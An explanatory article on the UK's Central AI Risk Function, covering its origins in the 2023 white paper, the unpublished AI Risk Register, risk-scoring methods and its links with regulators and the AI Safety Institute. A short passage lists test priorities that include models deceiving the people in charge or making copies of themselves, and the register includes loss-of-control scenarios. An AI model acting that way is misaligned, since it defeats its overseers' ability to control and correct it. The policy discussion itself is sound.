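# The UK's Central AI Risk Function

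## What the 2023 white paper proposed and how the team was set up

The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) was a team of policymakers and AI experts inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its job was to find and assess the risks that artificial intelligence poses to the country as a whole, and to keep the government's list of them, the AI Risk Register. It was not a regulator and could not give orders to companies.

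The team began as an entry in a list in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a DSIT white paper that Michelle Donelan, then DSIT's Secretary of State, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. White papers set out British government policy, often ahead of a law. In this case the government planned no law, at least at first, and most of the design follows from that choice.

### Existing regulators and what they would miss

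British regulators already dealt with AI before 2023, each within its own remit. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers software in medical devices. DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) counts 18 or more legal frameworks that indirectly affect AI, with no single body responsible for the whole.

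The white paper kept this arrangement and proposed no new AI regulator. Ministers would issue five principles for existing regulators to apply within their remits, using the powers they already had. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe, secure, fair, and as transparent as the context requires; someone should be accountable for them; and people should be able to contest a harmful outcome and get redress. DSIT expected eventually to ask Parliament to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but promised to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. DSIT argued that regulators know the risks in their own sectors best, and that legislating too early would burden firms and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

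AI products do not always fall neatly under a single regulator. DSIT gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate against some of them. The data protection regulator, the equality regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies would all have an interest. Joint guidance can deal with overlaps like this, but gaps are harder. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so regulators cannot close the gap on their own when software does the driving. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have so many uses that DSIT thought them unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit.

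DSIT proposed a set of "central functions", supporting tasks that central government would carry out itself. A July 2022 policy paper had offered only a small coordination layer, and its respondents, about 130 in all, often asked for more. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, describes the resulting design as having two elements, the principles for existing regulators and the central functions that support them.

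The division of labour between regulators and the central functions limited what CAIRF could do. Regulators have legal powers over the firms in their remit, while the central functions could only monitor, analyse, convene and advise. DSIT planned guidance that would encourage regulators to take the government's cross-cutting risk assessments into account, but would not oblige them to act on those assessments.

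DSIT also considered a single AI regulator with mandatory requirements aligned to the EU's AI Act. Its analysts estimated that this would cost about £7.6 billion over ten years, against £387 million for the preferred option of existing regulators with central functions, and £203 million for existing regulators with principles alone. Nearly all of the difference between the single regulator and the preferred option comes from the burden on business. The analysts put a money value on very few benefits, so every option shows a net loss, and the comparison doesn't show how much harm a central risk team might prevent. The preferred option also included the statutory duty on regulators, which the white paper postponed.

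### The central functions

DSIT's white paper lists seven functions:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the whole framework works
- helping regulators apply the principles consistently
- assessing AI risks across all sectors
- supporting innovators, including through "sandboxes" where firms try out new products with regulators' help
- educating businesses and the public
- horizon scanning, the systematic search for risks and opportunities that are only emerging
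- keeping the UK's approach compatible with rules abroad

CAIRF grew out of the cross-sectoral risk assessment function. DSIT's description of that function began with a risk register, which was to cover the whole economy and society and support regulators' internal risk assessments. A medicines regulator, for example, would still judge medical risks itself, while the register would give all regulators a shared overview of other risks.

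The function was also to monitor and review known risks and re-prioritise them as things changed. DSIT held that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk and not intervening in every case. Someone therefore has to decide which risks warrant intervention, and that decision starts with the ranking.

The team would also work with the horizon scanners to identify new risks. DSIT expected the function to cover risks of high impact and low probability, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) and biosecurity risks from AI. Large language models were to be a core focus. One suggestion was to monitor them through the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure than data or talent. This might include a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

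Finding risks that fall between regulators was the task that most clearly needed a central team. The function would identify risks that existing bodies did not cover adequately, and work with regulators to settle who was responsible when a risk was new or responsibility was disputed. If no regulator's remit covered a high-priority risk, the function would identify ways to close the gap, such as changing a regulator's remit. It was also meant to help regulators issue joint guidance, to share good practice in enforcement, and to support smaller regulators that lacked AI expertise.

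The white paper gives less detail on method. DSIT wanted computer scientists with a deep technical understanding of AI. It also wanted to learn from industries with highly developed risk management, including how they record failures and near misses. Regulators would have a key role in designing the risk framework so that it fitted their existing practices.

Horizon scanning would involve monitoring trends in AI development and bringing together companies, researchers and academics. Unlike risk assessment, it would look for opportunities as well as dangers. Individual regulators already did their own horizon scanning, but DSIT argued, as it had for risk assessment, that the work should also be done centrally because some developments cut across regulators' remits or fall between them, and only an economy-wide view would pick them up.

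### The timetable and the question of who would run it

Within six months of publishing the white paper, by the end of September 2023, DSIT planned to respond to the consultation on it and publish a roadmap for establishing the functions. In the following six months, it would agree partnerships with leading organisations to deliver the first functions. From the end of March 2024, it would deliver a first version of all the functions and publish a draft risk register for consultation.

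The government published its response to the consultation in February 2024, more than four months late, but the risk team was at work well before the target date for a full set of functions, so the steps did not follow the planned order.

The white paper left open who should run the functions in the long term. The government would run them at first, working with regulators and others and using existing activities where it could. One candidate for the longer term was the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators with digital duties coordinate, but DSIT pointed out that the forum had not been created to perform all the functions. DSIT accepted that more independent delivery might be valuable later, and promised that an updated roadmap would assess whether a government team or an independent body was better suited to the work. The choice had some bearing on how freely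 the team could speak, because a unit inside a department answers to ministers, who in this case also wanted to promote the AI industry.

### What respondents wanted and what worried them

The consultation ran for twelve weeks and closed on 21 June 2023. According to the government's response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), officials received 409 written submissions, or 359 after they removed duplicates, blanks and spam. They also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

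"Nearly all" respondents agreed that delivering the functions centrally would benefit the framework. This is strong support, but DSIT defines "nearly all" only as "a substantial majority" and gives no percentage. The figures are proportions of those who answered each question, not of all 359 respondents. Most submissions came from industry, business, trade unions and trade associations, and DSIT warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

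The main reason for the support was that many respondents expected overlaps, gaps and poor coordination if several regulators each took on AI alone. Around a third thought central functions were the most effective way to avoid contradictory guidance. Some (between a tenth and a fifth, in DSIT's usage) wanted the government to build the risk function first. Respondents also asked for the risk analysis to cover ethical risks, such as bias, and societal risks, such as changes in the labour market.

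The Royal Statistical Society objected that splitting responsibility among existing regulators "does not meet the scale of the challenge" and called for central leadership with one framework for every sector, as Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024) reported. This is an objection to the regulator-led design itself, so a central support team would answer only part of it.

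Respondents' doubts about the functions were about how they would be delivered. Many wanted more detail on what each function would do. A few suspected that other organisations were already doing some of the work and suggested mapping it first. Some wanted the functions to have a statutory basis or be run by an independent body. Respondents also stressed the need for money and technical expertise, especially for risk mapping, horizon scanning and evaluating the framework. DSIT met regulators at six roundtables. They were broadly in favour and thought the centre could be a useful point of contact, but insisted that it should not infringe their independence or legal remits.

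When asked which existing organisations should deliver one or more functions, about a third of respondents named regulators and about a quarter named the government. But in reply to a later question, nearly all agreed that government was best placed to deliver them. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the later question combined two propositions, that regulators should apply the principles and that government should oversee and run the centre, and offered no alternative. DSIT took the result as support for its plan that government would deliver the functions initially.

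In its autumn 2023 explainer *Artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Government said it was unclear whether the proposed activities would produce a central unit "sufficiently capable and authoritative" to support the regulators and coordinate their work. DSIT was by then setting up such a unit.

### The team and its founding date

In the February 2024 response, DSIT announced that it had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors continuously. The team combined expertise in risk, regulation and AI, and its members had backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. It would also evaluate how well interventions by government and regulators were working, a task the white paper had not listed for the risk function. DSIT was also considering a risk management framework similar to the one developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Risk assessment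 was the most advanced of the central functions. DSIT described it as already established and said horizon scanning would extend it.

Because of this announcement, February 2024 often appears as the date of CAIRF's creation. A written statement to Parliament of 6 February, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2024), also suggests this date. In it, the government said it had "taken steps to establish the central function", starting by recruiting the new team.

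The evidence for an earlier date is better. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023, already referred to the department's "recently established Central AI Risk Function". Markson (2023) used the phrase in the trade press on 3 November, in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, but the wording is so close to DSIT's that it hardly counts as separate confirmation. Lord Vallance of Balham, answering for DSIT in December 2024, gave the date as autumn 2023 in a reply included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

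CAIRF dates from autumn 2023 and existed by the first days of November. The February 2024 papers gave a fuller public account of the team as part of announcing a larger "central function", which also covered regulators' skills and powers, coordination and evaluation. CAIRF was the part that dealt with risk. The passage introducing the new team does not use CAIRF's name, which makes CAIRF and the central function easy to confuse. Saqib Bhatti, a minister answering for DSIT, connected the two on 19 February 2024, when he told MPs that CAIRF had been "established as part of our central functions", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The team's name also varied in official use. Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with the team, puts the initials CAIRF after the words "Central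 AI Risk Toolkit Team".

Vallance said CAIRF's mission was to "continuously identify, assess and prepare for risks associated with AI". Others were mostly responsible for reducing those risks. According to Bhatti, CAIRF monitored the risks on the register and identified a "risk owner" for each across government, while DSIT handled mitigations that cut across departments. In a further answer from early 2024, also on Parallel Parliament, DSIT called mitigation a "cross-Government effort" involving the departments, agencies and regulators that own the risks.

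The government's descriptions of CAIRF do not include its headcount, its budget or the name of its head. The nearest figures, in the DSIT response, cover all of the department's AI staff. That staff grew from around 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, across a new AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, with plans for more than 270 in 2024. The figures do not show how many of those people worked on the register.

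## How the AI Risk Register worked and why it was not published as promised

DSIT introduced the AI Risk Register in 2023, but no edition of it or description of its method seems to have become public. Outsiders know about it mostly from ministers' written answers to questions from MPs and peers. Several of these answers omit the information requested.

### From identification to tracking

A risk goes on the register after CAIRF identifies it. In February 2024 an MP asked what criteria decided this. In a reply recorded on Parallel Parliament, Saqib Bhatti said CAIRF would examine factors that many risks share, such as what AI models can do, how widely people adopt them, how developers release them and which actors are involved. CAIRF would also look at how far existing safeguards reduced a risk and where gaps remained. In a hypothetical case, a model that writes convincing scam messages would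 be more worrying if anyone could download it and banks had no good way to stop the payments. These factors help in assessing a risk, but they don't settle whether it belongs on the register, and Bhatti gave no minimum level of likelihood or harm.

CAIRF then assesses the risks centrally. In a September 2024 answer for DSIT, published on Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark said the register helps the government track risks and "reduce their impact and likelihood". This suggests that each entry includes an estimate of both, but no minister has described the scale or explained who checks the estimates.

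CAIRF then identifies the risk owner, which is often a body other than DSIT. Another MP asked whether DSIT had to act within a set time once a risk was on the register. Bhatti replied, on Parallel Parliament, that the right plan depends on the nature of the risk. Biased recruitment software and AI-assisted bioweapons do need different timetables, but the government could set a separate deadline for each risk. Bhatti mentioned no deadlines, and without them nobody outside government can tell whether a risk owner is late.

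After that, CAIRF monitors the entry. Lord Vallance told the Lords in February 2025 that CAIRF "actively maintained" the register, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not say how often CAIRF reviews an entry or what happens when an owner makes no progress.

### What ministers disclosed and what they withheld

Ministers were more open about the register's scope. In answers from 2024 and early 2025, they said it covered national security, the economy and society. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, added defence, which may have been new to the register or just part of a fuller description. He also said on Parallel Parliament that the register includes loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer control an AI system. This seems to be the only specific kind of entry that a minister has confirmed.

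The number of risks on the register is still unknown. In March 2024 an MP asked how many risks DSIT had identified and how many it had put on the register. The gap between the two figures would have shown how selective CAIRF was. Bhatti's reply, on Parallel Parliament, contains neither figure nor a reason for omitting them. Publishing a count alone seems unlikely to cause harm.

Answers to questions about AI's dangers also did not reveal what was in the register. When Lord Patten asked about the risk of attacks on the UK using cheap open-source models, Vallance mentioned the register but did not say whether it included this risk. In January 2026 an MP asked what assessment DSIT had made of AI's risks and its effect on society. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, gave an answer, recorded on Parallel Parliament, that cited the AI Security Institute's tests of advanced models but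 did not mention the register.

### Common scenarios and causal maps

The Government Digital Service published the AI Risk Management Toolkit in September 2026 for teams that build, buy or run AI systems in government. According to the toolkit, CAIRF was preparing common scenarios for high-level AI risks and mapping the causes of those risks, so that teams could address the causes as well as the effects.

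Suppose a department uses AI to pick out suspicious benefit claims, and the system wrongly flags many disabled claimants. A causal map might trace the problem to old data from years when investigators checked these claimants more often than others, and also to staff who accept the flag without reading the file. Better data would fix only the first cause. The second could occur in any department where staff rely on an AI system's advice, so a single CAIRF map could help many teams.

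The Government Digital Service asks departments to share their logs of AI risks, partly to help it and CAIRF decide which risks most deserve a causal map and a set of worked-out remedies. Departments do not have to comply, and the number that have shared any logs is not public.

### A worked example of risk scoring

The toolkit also contains a scoring method. A team rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two. For example, a team might think there is a 30% chance that a fault in its AI tool will take a service offline for 12 hours. A probability between 20% and 50% scores 3 and an outage of 8 to 24 hours scores 4, so the risk scores 12 out of a possible 25. The team then compares the risk with its department's "risk appetite", the amount of risk the department is willing to take, and decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, pass it to someone better placed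 to manage it, or accept it.

Multiplying the scores is quick and easy to explain, but it can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a 90% chance of losing £30,000 scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which makes 10. A 4% chance of losing £1 billion scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes 5, so it ranks lower. Yet the expected loss, the probability times the amount, is £27,000 in the first case and £40 million in the second.

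The scales lose detail at both ends. The top impact level starts at a loss of £1 million, so losses of £2 million and £1 billion get the same score. The bottom likelihood level covers everything under 5%, so a one-in-25 chance is scored the same as a one-in-a-million chance. Teams may weight scores by importance, which helps them express priorities but doesn't restore the lost detail.

This may not matter much for a single project, because few departmental tools could cost anyone £1 billion. It would matter a great deal for a register that includes loss of control. But the toolkit's method is for individual projects. CAIRF has not published its method for the register, and nothing on the record shows that it multiplies scores in this way.

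The government has used a finer scale elsewhere. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) is a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, and its likelihood scores concentrate on rare events:

| Likelihood score | AI Risk Management Toolkit | National Risk Register 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | 1% to 5% |
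| 4 | 50% to 80% | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | over 80% | over 25% |

Three of the National Risk Register's five likelihood levels fit inside the toolkit's lowest one. The National Risk Register's percentages also apply to a set period, which is two years for malicious risks such as terrorist attacks and five years for the rest. The toolkit's likelihood table gives no period, so two teams could mean quite different things by "30%".

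### AI in the national risk registers

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2023 edition covers 89 risks. For each one, the responsible department assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of events that is still plausible. Impact includes deaths and injuries, economic damage, disruption to essential services and several other kinds of harm.

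AI is not among the 89 risks in the 2023 edition of the government's risk register, which scores only acute risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response. The government classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears down the economy, society or security. Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* reported that the passage on AI mentioned uncertainty about its effects and the government's commitment to set up a central risk function. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) listed AI among the chronic risks that the government had "dropped". That word seems wrong for AI, which had never featured in the register before, according to Tech Monitor (2023).

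Critics thought this treatment was too thin. Darren Jones, a Labour MP then in opposition, complained that the document "barely mentioned" AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the danger. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the planned central function but pointed out that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though it could, for instance, make accidents and cyberattacks worse. The government had partly conceded this by describing AI's risks in its own text as both chronic and acute.

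Later events have strengthened the think tank's objection. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was planning how to respond to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent suddenly disabled a hospital's computers, that would be an emergency under the National Risk Register's definition.

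The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes. According to Clark's summary on Parallel Parliament that month, the analysis raised concerns that AI progress could outpace safety measures, that people could misuse the technology, and that it could disrupt society and the economy. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science designed the analysis for planners to use alongside the National Risk Register.

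The AI Risk Register is narrower in subject than the National Risk Register or the Chronic Risks Analysis, but it covers AI risks of every kind, sudden or slow. It is also the only one of the three that the public can't read. When an MP asked whether loss-of-control scenarios would go into the next National Risk Register, Jarvis made no commitment in his February 2026 answer. He replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it, and that the unpublished AI Risk Register includes loss of control. He did not say whether an entry on the AI register can move into the national one, or who would decide.

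### The promise to publish

The 2023 white paper promised a draft register for consultation after March 2024. In February 2024 DSIT changed the plan to "targeted consultations" with regulators, academics, civil society and industry over the following months. This was a smaller commitment, because officials can show a document to invited experts without publishing it. DSIT does not appear to have released any results from these consultations, and it is unclear whether they took place.

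Bhatti made the firmest promise a month later, in the same answer where he declined to give the number of risks. He told MPs that the white paper had committed the government to publishing the register, and added, "This will commence from Spring 2024." The word "commence" allowed for publication in stages, but he attached no other condition.

The government had not published the register by the end of spring. Labour won the general election in July 2024, and in September an MP asked whether the new Secretary of State planned to introduce an AI risk register. The question suggests that even an interested MP could find out little about the existing one, which was then about a year old. Clark replied that the register had existed since 2023 and described its purpose, but did not mention publication, which the MP had not asked about.

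In December 2024 a member of the Lords asked whether the government would introduce the register that the previous government had announced. Vallance described it much as Clark had and, according to Parallel Parliament, said that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on its understanding of AI risks. He neither renewed nor withdrew the promise. When an MP asked in July 2025 what DSIT was doing to raise awareness of AI's risks, Clark named the National Security Strategy, the Chronic Risks Analysis and the AI Security Institute, but not the register.

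No later release of the register is known, nor is any freedom of information request for it or refusal of one. Some requests may not have been publicised, so this is weak evidence that no one has tried.

Ministers have never explained why the register did not appear. The election is the most obvious explanation for the missed date, since departments hold back most announcements during a campaign, but it does not explain why the register stayed unpublished for the next two years. A new government does not have to keep its predecessor's promises, and Labour ministers never repeated this one, so the plan may have lapsed without anyone deciding against it. Officials may also have judged the contents too sensitive to publish, and the written answers are consistent with either explanation.

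### Publication or secrecy

The best argument for publishing the register is that outsiders could point out missing risks, and MPs could see which department owns each risk and ask about its progress. The government accepts this reasoning for other dangers. It describes the 2023 National Risk Register as "transparent by default" and counts outside academics and experts among its intended readers because they can challenge the assessments.

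Firms could use the register too. A company that sells recruitment software could check its own list of risks against the government's for anything it had overlooked. Regulators would benefit in the same way, but that is a weaker reason to publish the register, because CAIRF could share it with them in confidence.

Ministers have not said why the register should stay secret, but there are several possible reasons. The first is national security. Bhatti said that CAIRF looks at where gaps remain in the country's defences against a risk, and a list of those gaps would interest a hostile state or a criminal group. That list would also be the most useful part of the register for holding departments to account. Some entries may draw on information that AI companies gave in confidence. Officials might also write more blandly if they expected the register to be published.

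The National Risk Register shows how to handle the first two problems. It is based on a classified assessment and leaves out only what there was a specific reason to remove. It still includes scenarios for cyberattacks on nuclear sites and the electricity network. The worry about blandness is harder to answer, but it applies equally to the classified assessment, and the government published a version of that anyway. A short public edition of the AI register, with the name of each risk, its owner and a rough ranking, would probably meet most of the need for scrutiny and reveal little sensitive information. None of the arguments for secrecy explains why ministers could not say how many entries the AI register has.

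The estimates may also not be very good, which is another reason for caution. The Government Digital Service warns project teams that AI is too new to have much historical data, and tells them to combine what data there is with tests, experiments and expert judgement. CAIRF must face the same shortage on a larger scale. If it published a ranking based mostly on judgement, firms might think the numbers were more reliable than they are.

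### Better evidence from incident reports

One remedy is to collect evidence of what has already gone wrong. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues proposed this in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, published in August 2023, shortly before CAIRF began work. The briefing was a joint project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They called for a systematic way to gather and share analyses of AI incidents to reveal patterns of harm. They also wanted developers to report more about their models to regulators, and the government to measure trends such as job losses from AI.

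Incident reports could improve a risk register by helping assessors estimate how likely each risk is. If 200 public bodies use similar software and ten report the same serious fault within a year, the assessors can start from a rate of about 5% a year and adjust it for unreported faults. Near misses, where something almost went wrong, help assessors estimate the likelihood of rarer events because there are more near misses to count.

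Reports would also bring in people whom officials might not think to ask. Janjeva and colleagues point out that a risk to one community may already be harming another, and they urge policymakers to learn from people AI has directly harmed. A process that relies on experts imagining the future can miss such harm.

Past incidents are much less useful for judging unprecedented dangers. There are no earlier cases of catastrophic loss of control to count, though smaller failures of control might give some warning. Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, so a voluntary scheme would probably undercount them.

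The government was still considering the idea three years later. In his October 2026 statement, Narayan said that ministers were looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how others could learn from AI incidents, as part of a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords. He did not mention the AI Risk Register. The bill focuses on essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, so the reports might cover only part of what the register does. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including that incident reporting was not mandatory and that the government had not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much.

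## How the team worked with regulators and the AI Safety Institute

CAIRF relied on other bodies to reduce the risks on its register. It also needed evidence of what the newest models could do, which DSIT sought from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI.

CAIRF had no authority over risk owners or companies. It couldn't tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, which AI risk to tackle first, or make a developer withdraw a product. If a risk owner was slow to act, CAIRF could try to persuade it. If that failed, CAIRF could only turn to ministers, who could find money, change a regulator's remit or propose a law.

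Departments were probably easier to reach. By February 2024, DSIT had arranged for every department to have a lead AI minister and was setting up a group of ministers to coordinate AI work across government.

The risks of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were the hardest to assign to an owner. DSIT accepted that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that design and train these models, because most of the rules apply to whoever uses AI in a product or service. For example, an accountancy firm might buy a recruitment tool that discriminates because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased data. The firm would probably be liable under equality law, though it may have had no way to spot the fault. Some laws, including data protection and competition law, do apply to developers, but where none did, CAIRF could only record the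 gap.

### Guidance and the steering committee

DSIT's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation set out several ways for the centre to support regulators, including guidance on the five AI principles. DSIT published this guidance, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), the same day. It offers regulators questions to consider, such as what a fair outcome would look like in their field, and lists technical standards they might recommend to firms. DSIT let each regulator decide how to consider the principles.

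The guidance also explains what regulators would get from the central risk work, though it never uses the name CAIRF, only "central function". DSIT's experts were already analysing AI risks, and regulators would be able to use the results when assessing risks in their own sectors. In return, regulators would tell DSIT how firms were applying the principles, which would help officials spot gaps in regulators' powers or skills. If a health regulator and a financial regulator each reported a fault in the same model, for example, DSIT might be the first to notice that they had the same problem.

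DSIT promised a second phase of guidance by summer 2024, with more detail on what the central function could offer, and then a third phase of joint work between regulators. It does not appear to have published the second phase. DSIT has not explained why, though the July 2024 election may be the reason.

It is also unclear whether the steering committee ever met. In February, DSIT said the committee would bring together government representatives and key regulators by spring 2024 to share knowledge and coordinate. On 1 May, the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) still referred only to "proposals" for a committee, whose stated purpose had grown to overseeing the development of the whole regulatory framework. The committee would have been a natural place to decide which regulator should be responsible for a disputed risk.

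### The £10 million for regulators

DSIT also announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills and tools. It acknowledged that some regulators had the right expertise and others were less prepared. The money would pay for research and practical tools, including some that regulators would develop together. DSIT planned to work out the best uses with them over the following months. It is unclear how DSIT divided the money or what tools resulted.

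The package would have come to about £770,000 each if shared equally among the 13 regulators that DSIT asked for AI plans that spring. That might pay for a small team for a few years. Ofcom already had about 60 AI experts by March 2024. The AI Security Institute, as AISI is now called, says it receives £66 million a year. The package and the institute's funding pay for different things, but comparing them gives some idea of the government's priorities.

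### What the regulators' plans said about CAIRF

In February 2024, ministers wrote to the 13 regulators and asked each to publish its approach to AI by 30 April. DSIT encouraged them to cover the AI risks in their sectors, what they were doing about those risks, whether they had the right skills, and their plans for the next 12 months. This information would have been useful to CAIRF, which needed to know what safeguards already existed.

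This request had the clearest result of all the measures. All 13 regulators had published an update by 1 May, including the Bank of England, the Health and Safety Executive and the nuclear regulator. DSIT had also asked for an update from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, but the office was missing from the published list. The trade body techUK called the plans a "litmus test" of the government's ability to deliver its approach. The plans were uneven in quality, however, and a legal briefing, Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK regulatory outlook May 2024* (2024), noted "wide variation" in how engaged the regulators were with AI.

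At least one regulator dealt directly with CAIRF. In *Ofcom's strategic approach to AI 2024/25*, Ofcom (2024) promised to "collaborate closely" with the team to identify, measure and monitor AI risks. It had already talked to the government about setting CAIRF up and how regulators might work with it. This evidence is valuable because it comes from outside DSIT, but Ofcom mostly described early discussions and plans, and gave no example of a CAIRF assessment that had changed its work. Ofcom also had its own extensive programme for identifying AI risks, which had highlighted synthetic media (such as deepfakes), personalised content and prices, and network security.

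The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, put less emphasis on working with CAIRF. Its *AI Update* lists the bodies it planned to work with over the following year, including the Bank of England, the Payment Systems Regulator and other digital regulators, but not CAIRF. This suggests that CAIRF was not central to the FCA's plans, though the two may still have had contact.

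Ministers made a similar request in January 2026, with a different emphasis. Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors replying for the Bank of England, wrote that ministers wanted a plan for enabling "safe AI innovation" and annual reports on how regulation had helped AI-driven innovation and growth. In 2024 DSIT had encouraged regulators to analyse the risks in their sectors. The deputy governors do not mention such analysis in their summary of the new request, so the new reports may be less useful for a central risk register.

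### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and its hub

Through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, CAIRF could reach four regulators at once: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. Ofcom said the forum was one of the channels through which it discussed CAIRF with government. The forum did not include the regulators for medicines, energy and nuclear safety, among others, so CAIRF needed separate links with them.

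The government also funded the forum's AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for firms whose products fall under several regulators. DSIT planned to open it in spring 2024. A company selling an AI assistant that gives financial advice over the phone, for instance, might have questions about financial rules, personal data and telecoms. It could take them all to the hub and get tailored support. The hub would also publish case studies for other firms.

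DSIT expected to learn from the pilot as it put its regulatory approach into practice, but it described no role for CAIRF in the hub. CAIRF could still have used the firms' questions to find where rules overlap. The questions would probably have been less helpful for finding gaps, because a company trying to launch a product has little reason to ask about harms that no regulator covers.

The DRCF's members did some horizon scanning and coordination of their own. The FCA said the DRCF would research deepfakes in 2024–25, and in October 2024 the DRCF published a joint view of AI and transparency, according to A&O Shearman's *UK AI*. This work overlapped with the tasks the white paper had given to the centre. CAIRF was joining an existing network of regulators, some of whom had studied AI for longer than it had.

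### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to AISI

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. It had an initial £100 million, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor from outside government, chaired it. In November 2023 the government made it a permanent institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says this followed four months of building the team. The taskforce's testing and safety research moved to the institute, while DSIT kept the work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities.

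DSIT gave the institute four early priorities for testing:

- whether models could help people do harm, for example through cybercrime or biological weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- how well models' safeguards resist misuse
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge or making copies of themselves

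AISI is not a regulator either. It does not certify models as safe, and it is not responsible for decisions to release them. It also relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Leading developers had promised the taskforce "priority access", and DSIT hoped they would extend this to AISI. WiredGov reported that in May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release and to publish the developer's reasons. Publicity is one of the few ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to cooperate.

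The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By mid-2026 AISI was testing leading models before their release and had more than 100 technical staff. The examples it gave of its current research included cyberattacks, safeguards, human control of AI, and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias, which was one of its original testing priorities. If AISI now does less on bias, a central risk team would need to get more of its evidence on it from bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

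### How test results would reach CAIRF

In November 2023 DSIT said that AISI would work with CAIRF and other parts of government to pass on up-to-date information about advanced AI and its safety. DSIT argued that this would help regulation keep up with the technology.

AISI's tests and CAIRF's assessments serve different purposes. A test might show that a new model finds software flaws twice as fast as the last one. Judging what this means for hospitals also requires information that testing the model can't provide, such as how old their computers are, how quickly they install updates, and how well they would cope if their systems failed. CAIRF could combine AISI's result with what the health service knew and revise the risk's place on the register.

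DSIT said that AISI would share its findings "appropriately", but did not explain how often AISI would report to CAIRF or in how much detail. Some results could be too sensitive to share widely, because AISI draws on secret national security knowledge and companies' confidential information. No published example shows an AISI test result changing an entry on the register, possibly because the register and many test results are confidential.

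AISI could also work directly with regulators. In 2026 Ofcom worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief organisations on cyber risks after Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *UK Ofcom sets out AI safety and innovation strategy*. Direct contact makes sense for an urgent warning because going through a central register would add a step. A smaller regulator without such contacts would need more help from central government. AISI later had its own risk analysis team, which makes the division of labour with CAIRF harder to define.

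### An illustration: scams with cloned voices

A hypothetical case shows how the team, regulators and the AI Safety Institute would work together. A company is about to release a model that can copy a person's voice from a short recording and hold a convincing phone conversation. Criminals could use it to call thousands of people, pretend to be a relative in trouble and ask for money.

AISI might test the model before release, if the company agreed. It would check how convincing the voice was and how easily someone could get around the safeguards. If the safeguards were weak, AISI could tell the company and CAIRF, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

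CAIRF would then assess the wider risk. It might look at how many people were likely to get such calls, how much they could lose, and whether banks' checks would stop the payments. It would update the register and identify a risk owner, probably the Home Office, which leads on fraud policy.

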